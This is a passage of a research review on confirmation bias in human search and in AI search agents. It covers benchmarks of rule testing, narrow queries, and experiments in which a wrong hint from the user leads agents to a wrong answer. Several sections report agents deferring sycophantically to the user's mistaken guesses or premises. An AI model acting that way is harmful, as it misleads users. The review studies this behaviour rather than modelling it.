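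Klayman and Ha argue that testing for the expected trait was reasonable in itself, and that the problem was the particular questions. A question is diagnostic if the answer is likely to differ depending on whether the hypothesis is true. The party question is a poor one because extraverts and introverts answer it similarly. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test of introversion, but the answer can go against the hypothesis. Later studies offered people better questions and found that they chose reasonably diagnostic ones, although they still preferred questions they would expect to be answered "yes" if the hypothesis were true. Snyder and Swann's list may therefore have made their students look worse at testing than they were.

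*Information selection and use in hypothesis testing* reports that people can be sensitive to how diagnostic a question is, yet pay too little attention to how much each answer reveals. For example, someone might test whether a person is an extrovert by asking if they ever go to parties. A "yes" is weak evidence because an introvert could easily say the same, while a "no" is much stronger evidence that the person is an introvert. People who treat the two answers as equally informative will infer too much from the "yes", so a preference for questions that expect a "yes" can lead them to believe the hypothesis too strongly.

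### Language models on the number task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning before each answer, which made eleven configurations. Each starting triple fitted four rules, any of which could be the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 turns. There were 80 test episodes. A model succeeded in an episode if it stated the right rule at any point.

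With instructions close to Wason's, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration made more positive than negative tests. The ratio of negative (incompatible) to positive (compatible) tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, which means that the share of negative tests ranged from about one in eight to about four in ten.

These ratios are not directly comparable to Wason's 1.79 and 0.24. Jhaveri and colleagues compared each triple only with the guess the model had just stated, while Wason also compared reasons with later triples. The models also had to alternate between guessing and testing, and they received no feedback on their guesses. Wason's students could test as often as they liked before announcing a rule, and they learned at once if it was wrong.

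A more serious problem is that Jhaveri and colleagues interpret positive tests as bias, which makes sense only if the hidden rules are broad, and not all of them were broad enough. The test set includes "all end with 1", "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers". Suppose the starting triple is −1, −81, −91, the hidden rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "all odd". Every number ending in 1 is odd, so every triple that fits the rule also fits the guess, and a negative test can never refute the guess. The model needs to try a positive test such as 3, 5, 7, but the ratio would count this correct choice as a sign of bias.

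### Whether negative testing causes success

Across models and prompts, Jhaveri and colleagues found that higher ratios, meaning larger shares of negative tests, went with higher success. But their comparison of the same models with and without reasoning casts doubt on the idea that models fail because they test their guesses too positively. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 33 to 41 per cent even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

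The difference is small, only seven rules in 80 episodes, but the two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same direction. Excluding the rules that a model guessed correctly before any test makes the difference clearer, because how the model tested cannot explain those correct guesses.

| Model | Reasoning | Rules found, of 80 | Right before any test | Found after testing | Ratio of incompatible to compatible tests |
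|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 17 | 7 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 33 | 12 | 21 | 0.14 |

With reasoning, all three models found more than twice as many rules after testing, and the ratio fell by more than half. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that reduced bias does not explain the gains from reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o is an extreme case of success without help from testing. It found 11 per cent of the rules, all at its first guess.

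Comparing solved and unsolved episodes within each configuration also gives a mixed result. GPT-4o can't be compared this way because it never solved an episode by testing. Of the other ten configurations, six had a higher ratio in the episodes they solved and four had a lower one. Gemini's ratio was higher in solved episodes (0.85) than in unsolved ones (0.56), as the causal explanation predicts, but the ratio for Qwen3-14B with reasoning was lower in solved episodes (0.13) than in unsolved ones (0.19).

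A more likely explanation is that success depends on both thinking of the right rule and choosing a test that separates it from other possible rules. Reasoning could improve the first ability enough to outweigh a decline in negative testing. In a check that fits this explanation, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 reasoning models a list of the possible rules and told them that each was equally likely. Qwen3-32B then succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes with only four tests, and its ratio rose to 1.00. The episodes were different, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the models seem to have tested more widely once they had the list.

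Negative testing may still help, since prompts that asked for opposing tests raised the reasoning models' success in the main experiment. But when Qwen3-14B was given the list of rules, one such prompt doubled its ratio and left its success unchanged at 79 per cent. The ratio is one of several influences on success, and a poor measure of how well a model tests its ideas.

### Results from newer models

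The models in that study all date from 2025 or earlier. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, on a task designed around Klayman and Ha's analysis. They replaced numbers with words, partly because the 2-4-6 task very likely appears in the models' training data. In one game, the model is given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, and has to find the hidden category, "animal". The starting examples always come from a narrower category than the answer, so a first guess tends to be too narrow, and only negative tests can refute it. The model has up to 20 turns and, unlike in Jhaveri and colleagues' version, is told whether its final guesses are correct.

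GPT-5.2-Chat had the best result, finding the category in 75 per cent of the 100 games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were positive. Among the models that answered without extended reasoning, between 66 and 82 per cent of tests were positive, and the best of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 41 per cent of games. So the simpler models showed the human pattern, while some of the strongest showed the reverse. Reasoning alone did not guarantee success, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, succeeded in only 12 per cent of games.

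Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess related to the true rule. They had another model, GPT-5-Mini, classify that relation at every test, then counted how often a test refuted the current guess. This happened in 59 per cent of tests for GPT-OSS-20B and 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick. Models that made more positive tests refuted their guesses much less often (a rank correlation of −0.94, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). At least for this task, the share of positive tests is a fair measure of ineffective testing.

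The link between fewer positive tests and success is also stronger evidence here than in the number task, because it held across individual games in an analysis that allowed for differences between models. But harder games could have led to both more positive tests and more failures. Refuting guesses was also not enough to succeed, since GPT-OSS-20B made fewer positive tests than GPT-5.2-Chat and refuted its guesses more often, but found fewer categories. GPT-5.2-Chat did test its guesses, but some were of the wrong kind. In 23 of its 25 failures, it had at some point tried a guess about spelling or other surface features of the words, such as their first letter.

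These games cannot show whether the strong models choose tests to suit the problem or always prefer negative tests, because guesses in the games were usually too narrow and either approach would do well. Games in which the first guess is usually too broad would separate the two explanations, since a good tester should switch to positive tests.

### What carries over to search agents

Of the human findings discussed so far, positive testing is the most likely to appear in agents, because it doesn't depend on wanting to be right. Snyder and Swann's students did it with hypotheses they had no reason to believe, and Wason's participants had no stake in a rule about numbers. The newer results support predicting it only as a default, which weaker models should show more often and some strong reasoning models may abandon.

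It is also the finding that researchers can most easily mislabel as bias. When an agent is trying to find out who wrote a book, its guess is one person out of a very large number, and so is the correct answer. Klayman and Ha's conditions therefore hold, and checking the suspected author is a sensible first move. Checking people at random would almost never find the real author.

An agent would show actual bias by keeping to its guess after clear evidence against it, or by favouring checks that would come out the same way whether or not the guess was right, like the question about livening up a party. An agent can run the second kind of check without intending to. Wason gave a truthful yes or no about any triple, but a search query that names the suspected author may mostly return pages that mention that person, as in the Tannerholt example.

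## Beliefs built into search terms

Someone who types "caffeine health risks" into a search engine will mostly get pages about risks, whatever the balance of the evidence. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants to find out how often people use one-sided search terms like this and how doing so affects their beliefs.

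Their opening example covers the period between the 2020 US presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration. The more Republican a state was, the more its Google users searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than the same phrases with Biden's name. The correlation with a state's Republican vote share was 0.53, but the other studies looked at individuals, and correlations across states are often larger than correlations across individuals.

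### The words people choose

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a Google search they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search on a seven-point scale, for example from health risks to health benefits. Searches rated away from the midpoint counted as directional. They made up 9 per cent of searches about future crime rates, 25 per cent of those about caffeine and 34 per cent of those about the economic impact of coronavirus. The share was similar in real searches about caffeine, where 26 per cent of 73 common Google searches were directional.

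Most people typed neutral search terms. The direction of their searches correlated only weakly with their beliefs (0.13 to 0.24), so beliefs accounted for roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in direction. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34 (about 12 per cent of the variation), when 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

In the four studies for which Leung and Urminsky report people's motives, only 5 to 11 per cent said they had chosen their search term to find support for what they believed. Leaving these people out of the food study barely changed the correlation (0.31). This result fits positive testing better than defence motivation, although people may not notice or admit their motives. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful looks for harms, much as Snyder and Swann's students asked a suspected extravert about parties. A search for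 "caffeine health risks" has the same flaw as the party question, because it will turn up some risks whether or not caffeine is bad for most people.

### How narrow results affect beliefs

A search engine can contribute to this mechanically, because keyword search favours pages that share the query's words. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford asked Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city. Google returned a claim that one website ranked it the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. When he asked whether Sheffield was safe, Google returned a claim that people generally consider it one of the safest major cities in the UK. Other people who tried opposite questions did not get different answers, so a pair of searches like this proves little.

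Leung and Urminsky tested the effect by assigning people's search terms at random, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs. Across six experiments with 1,658 people, some googled a phrase such as "Nuclear energy is good" and others googled its opposite. Afterwards their beliefs differed in the direction of the search, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates, 1.08 for caffeine and 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check whether the wording alone had swayed people, the researchers showed 251 others the same page of results under three different search terms. Beliefs did not differ by search term, so the search results had caused the change.

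In another experiment, people chose a food and wrote their own query, but the search engine secretly returned results about either the food's health benefits or its health risks. People shown the benefits rated the food healthier (4.30) than people shown the risks did (3.62). Leung and Urminsky report an effect size of 1.97, but their test statistic implies about 0.35. The 1.97 appears to be the standard deviation of the ratings.

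Chatbot answers had a similar effect. ChatGPT-3.5's replies to one-sided queries included the opposing view, yet people who read replies to opposite queries still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The search term could also affect people's choices. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands who had to choose an energy drink to take home, 52 per cent of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took the caffeinated one, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks.

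These experiments show what happens when everyone uses a loaded search term. Most people don't, so the effect on ordinary searching must be smaller. To measure it, one study asked 751 people to rate their beliefs about caffeine and write a search term. Some then searched with their own term, while the rest used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, those who started one point higher on the belief scale finished 0.64 points higher on average. Among those who used the broad term, the difference was 0.55 points.

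Broader results therefore weakened the influence of prior beliefs only slightly. In this study, the direction of people's own search terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7 per cent. Most of the persistence must have had other causes, such as reasonable reliance on what people already knew, or a tendency to discount what they read. Leung and Urminsky also tried to correct the effect, and had more success changing what the search engine returned than prompting the searchers.

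### Agents that search from memory

A search agent writes its own queries, so it can remove the slant in a user's question or add its own. Leung and Urminsky saw an AI-assisted version of Microsoft's Bing remove the user's slant, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" and "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". It did not do this consistently, and people's searches about caffeine on Bing still showed the narrow search effect.

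Any slant of the agent's own would have to come from its parametric knowledge. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how much agents depend on that knowledge, using BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long searches but have short answers. In a typical question, the agent must name a school from clues such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

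The models first answered the questions without any tools. Each had four attempts at a question and succeeded if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent of the questions from memory, well ahead of the other models, most of which scored between 20 and 26 per cent. With tools, MiniMax's score rose by 28.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by 49.4 points from 20.4 per cent, so most of its final score came from search.

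Next, they traced where the agents' queries came from, using a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document library. They called a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60 per cent late in the search. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the model used that evidence in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 per cent of the time.

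For the last test, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer. The agents could then search only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
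| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this kind of search than with no search. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents form hypotheses from memory and use search mainly to confirm them, a pattern they call intrinsic knowledge dependence.

### Seeking confirmation or trusting the results

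The drop from 26.1 to 6.2 is poor evidence for that conclusion. An agent that searched only to confirm its guess would presumably keep the guess when it found nothing better, so its score would stay close to what it achieved from memory. Instead, scores fell by about three-quarters. Fan and colleagues say that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. In effect, they are criticizing the agents for giving up their beliefs too easily, which is nearly the opposite of confirmation bias.

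The hard negatives are one possible explanation, because an agent that trusts its search results could abandon a correct guess because of them. Other evidence suggests that agents do trust what they find. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) exposed several research agents to a single misleading document. The average share of reports endorsing the false conclusion rose from 0 to 54.7 per cent.

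The instructions may also have contributed. Models without tools were told to commit to an answer and, when uncertain, to make their "best educated guess", while models with search were told by default to avoid "unsupported speculation". A searching agent that remembered the right answer but found no support for it might therefore have withheld it, and the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions throughout and test the irrelevant documents and the hard negatives separately. If misleading results cause the drop, it should largely disappear when the index contains only irrelevant documents.

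The origin of the queries is also weak evidence of bias. A guess that is right a fifth of the time is well worth checking, and checking it is ordinary positive testing. The measure also counts a query about a new rival candidate as model-originated if the model came up with that candidate, but an unbiased searcher should consider rivals. The rise in model-originated queries late in the search could also occur without bias, because an agent that has followed up every lead in its documents has to think of new ones.

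In logs of real searches, agents' queries often appear to draw on earlier results. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. On average, 54 per cent of the new words in a query had appeared in documents from earlier in the same session. Excluding near-duplicate queries, which add few new words and score zero if they add none, raises the average to about 70 per cent.

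The two studies are compatible. A new word can match an earlier document by coincidence, especially when the documents are about the same subject. Fan and colleagues instead looked for where a query's main idea came from. An agent could take an idea from memory and still take the words for it from the results.

The agents' neglect of supporting evidence is harder to explain, because an agent that simply trusted its search results should have used the good documents too. Some of the neglect may come from the measure, since a document that matches one clue in a complicated question may not look important until well after three rounds. Hard negatives may also be more persuasive than real evidence because they look relevant on the surface, while the relevance of real evidence can be less obvious. Fan and colleagues' results do not show whether either explanation is right.

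Their new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, gives better evidence that memory matters. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built, and no model answered even 2 per cent of them without tools. With tools, 11 models scored between 28 and 43 per cent, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. The new questions were apparently no harder to research, since people using only web search solved 30 per cent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 per cent of the new ones. So memory had probably raised the agents' scores on the older questions. But the agents could evidently discover answers as well as confirm remembered ones, because even with almost nothing to remember, they did about as well as people who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

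### Questions that lean one way

A starting belief can also come from the user's question. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues gave AI search products 168 debate questions that leaned to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They tested ordinary AI search, which writes a short answer with citations, and "deep research" modes, which write a long report after many steps. Another language model labelled each statement in an answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the question's slant. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one supporting and one opposing statement.

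The table shows the percentage of one-sided answers in August 2025.

| Product | Ordinary AI search | Deep research or similar mode |
|---|---|---|
| You.com | 51.6 | 63.1 |
| Microsoft Bing/Copilot | 48.7 | 94.8 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 | 63.1 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.5, then GPT-5) | 90.4 | 54.7 |
| Google Gemini | not tested | 80.1 |

More research did not reliably produce more balanced answers, although You.com's ARI research mode gave no one-sided ones. ARI drew on about 199 sources per answer, compared with 57 for You.com's other research mode and 18 for GPT-5's. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research mode why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not, it mostly argued for the side each question had taken.

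Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy. But someone who asks why we should ban bottled water is asking for reasons to ban it, so a list of those reasons answers the question. Stafford similarly points out that the wording of a question to a search engine carries information about what the person wants. The result also resembles that of Hillis and Crano's experiment on abortion, in which people mostly gathered material for whichever side they had to argue. If the question assigns a side in the same way, a one-sided answer need not be sycophantic.

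The study had no neutral versions of the questions, so it can't show which of these explanations is right or how often the products would have given one-sided answers anyway. Long answers are also less likely to count as one-sided, because they have more chances to include one opposing statement. GPT-5's research reports averaged 142 statements, while GPT-4.5's search answers averaged 12. Human raters checked the language model's judgements of confidence and factual support, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no such check of how it sorted statements into for and against.

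*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (2025) does include neutral questions. Models answered health questions using retrieved documents. Their answers were correct most often when the question leaned towards the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned the wrong way. This order held across all the models and datasets. Because the questions concerned facts, following a user's mistaken slant led to errors, and helpful documents often failed to correct them.

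Models also tend to accept premises in experiments that test only their answers. In *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses*, Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026) ran controlled prompting experiments on open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Olmo and Llama families. The models tended to reinforce the premises in users' queries, and their conclusions varied with whether the wording was positive or negative.

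In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that stronger reasoning helps only a little. They wrote questions on health, science and general knowledge that contained assumptions stated with varying degrees of certainty. Reasoning models were 2 to 11 per cent more accurate than other models but still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false assumptions. Their responses also varied with how strongly the question stated the assumption.

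These studies measured answers, so they cannot show whether a premise also changed what an agent searched for. A premise can change the search when it is a name, as Xiao and Yu found with users' wrong guesses.

### The human loop and the agent loop

People's beliefs influence their search queries, the queries determine the results, and the results leave those beliefs largely unchanged. An AI agent's queries should determine its results in the same way, because a search engine that matches words does so whether a person or an agent entered them.

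The first step is less certain, because Fan and colleagues measured whether queries came from a model's own ideas, but not whether they leaned towards an answer the model already favoured. To repeat Leung and Urminsky's first study with an agent, researchers would ask the model, without tools, whether caffeine is harmful, and then rate which way its queries about caffeine lean. A correlation near zero between the answers and the direction of the queries would mean that the human effect does not carry over to agents, even if every query came from the model's own ideas.

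After reading search results, agents may hold on to their beliefs less than people do. Leung and Urminsky's participants kept more than half of their initial differences after reading a page of results, while Fan and colleagues' agents often failed to give answers they could produce from memory. The measures are too different to compare directly, but the findings suggest that the results page may affect an agent's answer more than its starting belief does.

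Agents can also search again quickly and easily, which should help them escape a narrow first query, but in Ning and colleagues' logs they rarely broadened their searches. In these logs, 48 per cent of agent sessions contained only one query, compared with 78 per cent in earlier logs of people's web searches. When agents continued, 89 per cent of the next queries came within a minute. Of all the next queries, 32 per cent were near-duplicates of the one before and returned mostly the same documents, 22 per cent narrowed the query, 37 per cent moved to a different aspect of the topic, and only 9 per cent broadened the query. Agents followed nearly half of the broader queries immediately with a narrower one.

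This pattern could leave an agent stuck near its first idea, but it is not evidence of biased search. The logs contain neither the agents' instructions nor their answers, so a repeated query might be a careful check or a technical retry. Agents also may not search even when searching takes little effort. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) recorded small open agents working through about 7,400 questions that each required several facts. An agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model made only about 300 searches in total, while a 7-billion-parameter version made more than 18,000.

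Where the starting belief comes from also affects who ends up with the same error. People bring different beliefs to a search engine, so narrow searches tend to preserve their disagreements. An agent that takes its starting belief from the user could have the same effect, by giving people with opposite views opposite answers. But when the belief comes from training, the agent starts with much the same guess for every user. If that guess is wrong and the search fails to correct it, many people will get the same wrong answer, whatever they believed before they asked.

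## A wrong hint and a reordered results page

A starting belief is easiest to study when researchers plant it themselves and then record what the searcher does. One way to do this with people is to ask them to make a choice, let them look at the evidence again, and then ask them to choose again.

### People who have already chosen

Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, showed 28 people two patches of dots, each for 0.7 seconds, and asked which had more. After answering and rating their confidence, people had four seconds to look again, using the arrow keys to switch between the patches. They looked longer at the patch they had chosen, especially when they had been confident, even though comparing two patches takes a good look at both. The more their looking time favoured the chosen patch, the less often they changed their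 minds. People have no attitude about dots to protect, so an earlier choice is enough to produce this bias.

In a second experiment, 18 people did the task twice. In one session they chose where to look. In the other, the researchers set the viewing times, often showing one patch three times as long as the other. Viewing time had no effect in that session on whether people changed their minds. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that uneven viewing entrenches a belief only when people choose for themselves where to look.

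Another explanation is that people who look freely may look at the patch they already mean to pick, so their gaze would reveal the decision without causing it. Kaanders and colleagues argue against a version of this. They say looking bias was associated with confidence in the second choice only in the first experiment, but their results section reports the association in both. Free looking also did not make people more stubborn overall, since they changed their minds about equally often in the two sessions. Accuracy did not clearly differ either.

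*Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty* reports a similar case in which a biased search did not lead to more biased conclusions. People predicted the colour of a square drawn at random from a grid, and had a reason to hope for one colour. Those who had to uncover the grid themselves favoured evidence for the colour they wanted, but their predictions were no more wishful than those of people who saw the whole grid at once, apparently because searching longer reduced wishful thinking.

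A real search usually takes several queries. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024), 1,321 people searched three times on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. They rated their attitude from −3 to +3 before the first search and after each search. The average rating moved by 0.81 points after the first search and by about 0.4 after each of the others, so half of the movement came after the first search. Most of that first movement was towards a milder view. Searching may not have caused this, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, and no group rated its attitudes without searching.

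### Planting a wrong name

The fullest experiment of this kind on agents is Xiao and Yu's, which supplied the Tannerholt example. They wrote a program that fills sentence templates with invented names, dates and relationships, and used it to generate 1,000 small worlds. Each document is typically 17 or 18 words long. The program also records which candidate each document supports, so the researchers could classify every search and every document the agents opened without interpreting any text.

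The agents had the usual search tool and page reader. The search matched keywords and showed each document's title and about nine words of its text. Xiao and Yu tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Z.AI and MiniMax, and ran each model on the same world with and without the hint. The effect of the hint is the average difference between the two runs over 200 worlds, so an unusually hard world affects both conditions equally.

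In the Tannerholt world, the hint reads, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". Three documents support Corvane and a results page holds three, so a single query naming Corvane could fill the page with support for the wrong answer. If the agent then opens one of those documents and answers, it will never have seen Vantiel's name.

In the table, "surfaced" and "opened" give the percentage of runs in which the agent surfaced or opened at least one piece of counter-evidence. The last column gives the percentage of runs that still ended in a wrong answer containing the hinted name, counting only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence. Each arrow goes from the figure with no hint to the figure with a wrong hint.

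| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Surfaced (%) | Opened (%) | Wrong after opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
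| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

Even without a hint, the agents missed the counter-evidence in about a quarter of runs. Five models each found it in 151 of 200 worlds, probably because they entered nearly the same query, received the same page and seldom looked further.

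Luna and Sol lost the most accuracy, and they lost it at the query stage. When counter-evidence appeared in their search results, they nearly always opened it, and Sol never followed the hint after reading such evidence. Telling them to read more carefully would therefore not have addressed their problem.

Qwen3-Next's main problem was failing to open counter-evidence that it had surfaced. Without the hint, it opened counter-evidence in 77 per cent of the runs that surfaced it. If that rate had held with the hint, the small fall in surfacing would have reduced opening from 58 per cent of all runs to about 51 per cent, but it fell to 25.5 per cent.

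MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 mostly found and opened the counter-evidence but still gave more wrong answers with the hint. In runs where it had opened counter-evidence, MiniMax gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint 45 per cent of the time with the hint and 23 per cent without it, so about half of the 45 per cent reflects a general weakness in using the documents. GLM-5's rise from 1 to 25 per cent is a clearer effect of the hint.

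Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals allow for a fall of at most 1.6 points. The tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, returned no answer in 63 of 200 runs without the hint and 31 of 200 with it. That difference could distort the comparison in either direction, so Xiao and Yu left the model out. Results varied so much, even among one company's models, that no one can safely assume how models released since then would behave.

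### Whether the search engine caused it

With the hint, Luna put the suggested name in 79 per cent of its queries, up from 14 per cent without it. Sol's share rose from 15 to 68 per cent. On average, 84 per cent of Luna's searches in a run returned more documents for the hinted candidate than for the correct one, compared with 40 per cent without the hint. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they cannot separate the keyword engine's mechanical effect from a preference for agreeable documents.

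Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, got a different result with a different kind of engine, an embedding retriever, which matches texts by meaning even when they share no words. Their agents, built on the open models Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, answered 100 difficult questions from a collection of about 100,000 real documents. The hint was a wrong answer, usually one the same model had given from memory.

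The wrong hint made the agents more likely to end with the hinted answer, raising the share from 2 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 per cent for Nemotron. But it did not make them less likely to find pages containing the correct answer. Qwen3.5 retrieved 50.4 per cent of those pages without the hint and 51.4 per cent with it, while Nemotron's figure rose from 24.6 to 31.4 per cent. For Qwen3.5, the retrieved pages differed no more between runs with and without the hint than between two runs without it.

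So a wrong hint can affect the answer without narrowing the search, and the collapse in Luna's and Sol's results may depend on the keyword engine. Pagadala and colleagues' results don't settle whether it does, though. Their hint raised the share of queries naming the suggested answer by only 9 points for Qwen3.5 and 2 for Nemotron, while Luna's share rose by 65. Their collection also had no documents written to support the wrong answer, so there was less for a query naming it to retrieve. Running Luna on Xiao and Yu's worlds with an embedding retriever would test the engine's role directly.

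Opus 5's results show that the damage isn't inevitable with a keyword engine. The hint raised the share of its queries containing the suggested name from 16 to 29 per cent, but counter-evidence still came up as often as before. Searching for the suggested name is an ordinary positive test. It becomes harmful when the agent runs no other kind of query, and Luna had eight tool calls available.

### Whose hint it was

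An agent that followed the user's hint may have been sycophantic or reasonably trusting, and whether trust pays depends on how often users are right. Correct hints raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 43.5. If a share *s* of users' guesses are correct, Luna gains from hints overall when

30.5 × s > 43.5 × (1 − s), that is, when s > 0.59

A user who admits to being unsure may well fall short of 59 per cent. Agents also don't have to lose accuracy from wrong hints in order to gain it from correct ones. Wrong hints caused no detectable loss in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and correct hints raised accuracy by at least two points in every model that Xiao and Yu compared.

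Xiao and Yu tested the agents without a user's opinion by asking them to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was an improvement, in GLM-5. The people and works in these worlds were invented, so a model had no basis for a guess, and its hypothesis was unlikely to match the wrong candidate. The result shows that stating a baseless hypothesis does little harm. It is weak evidence that agents defer to users and have little attachment to their own ideas, because the test provides almost no evidence about hypotheses a model has reason to believe.

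Pagadala and colleagues come closer to testing that. They put the model's own wrong answer into the conversation, sometimes as the user's guess and sometimes as a tentative statement the agent had already made. The agents adopted it in 20.3 per cent of runs when it came from the user and 14.7 per cent when it came from the agent, but the wording differed too. When the user's message used the agent's exact words, the average difference disappeared, though Qwen3.5 followed the user more often and Nemotron less often. A tendency to agree with the user therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these two models. A wrong answer already in the context has some influence whoever seems to have written it.

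### Which human habits the agents resemble

Luna and Sol behaved most like the people in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, who typed their suspicion into the search box and received a page that supported it. Positive testing explains the queries, and the search engine then returns results that match them. Defence motivation fits poorly, because an agent protecting the hint should also have resisted the counter-evidence it read. These two models mostly accepted it, although they found it in only a few runs, which may have been unusually easy.

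Qwen3-Next's behavior is closest to that of people in the classic article-choice experiments, who see articles from both sides on a list and pick the one they agree with. It also resembles that of the people who kept looking at the patch of dots they had chosen, except that Qwen3-Next got its starting answer from the user. The match is incomplete because the published figures cover only whether it opened counter-evidence, not whether it opened documents that agreed with the user's guess. Qwen3-Next may have stopped searching after finding one document that confirmed the guess, and this bias in when to stop would produce the same figures as a bias in what to open.

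The results for GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5, and the extra errors MiniMax made because of the hint, most closely resemble a finding in people by Chaxel and colleagues. Their participants searched fairly but judged what they read in favour of the option they leaned towards. Sycophancy would produce the same pattern here.

These patterns could all occur without an agent feeling discomfort at being wrong. Most of the loss in each affected model came at one stage, and the stage differed between models. If a shared defensive motive caused the patterns, we would expect it to affect several stages in the same model, as it might in a person who avoids opposing articles and also dismisses the ones they can't avoid.

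### How people use the order of results

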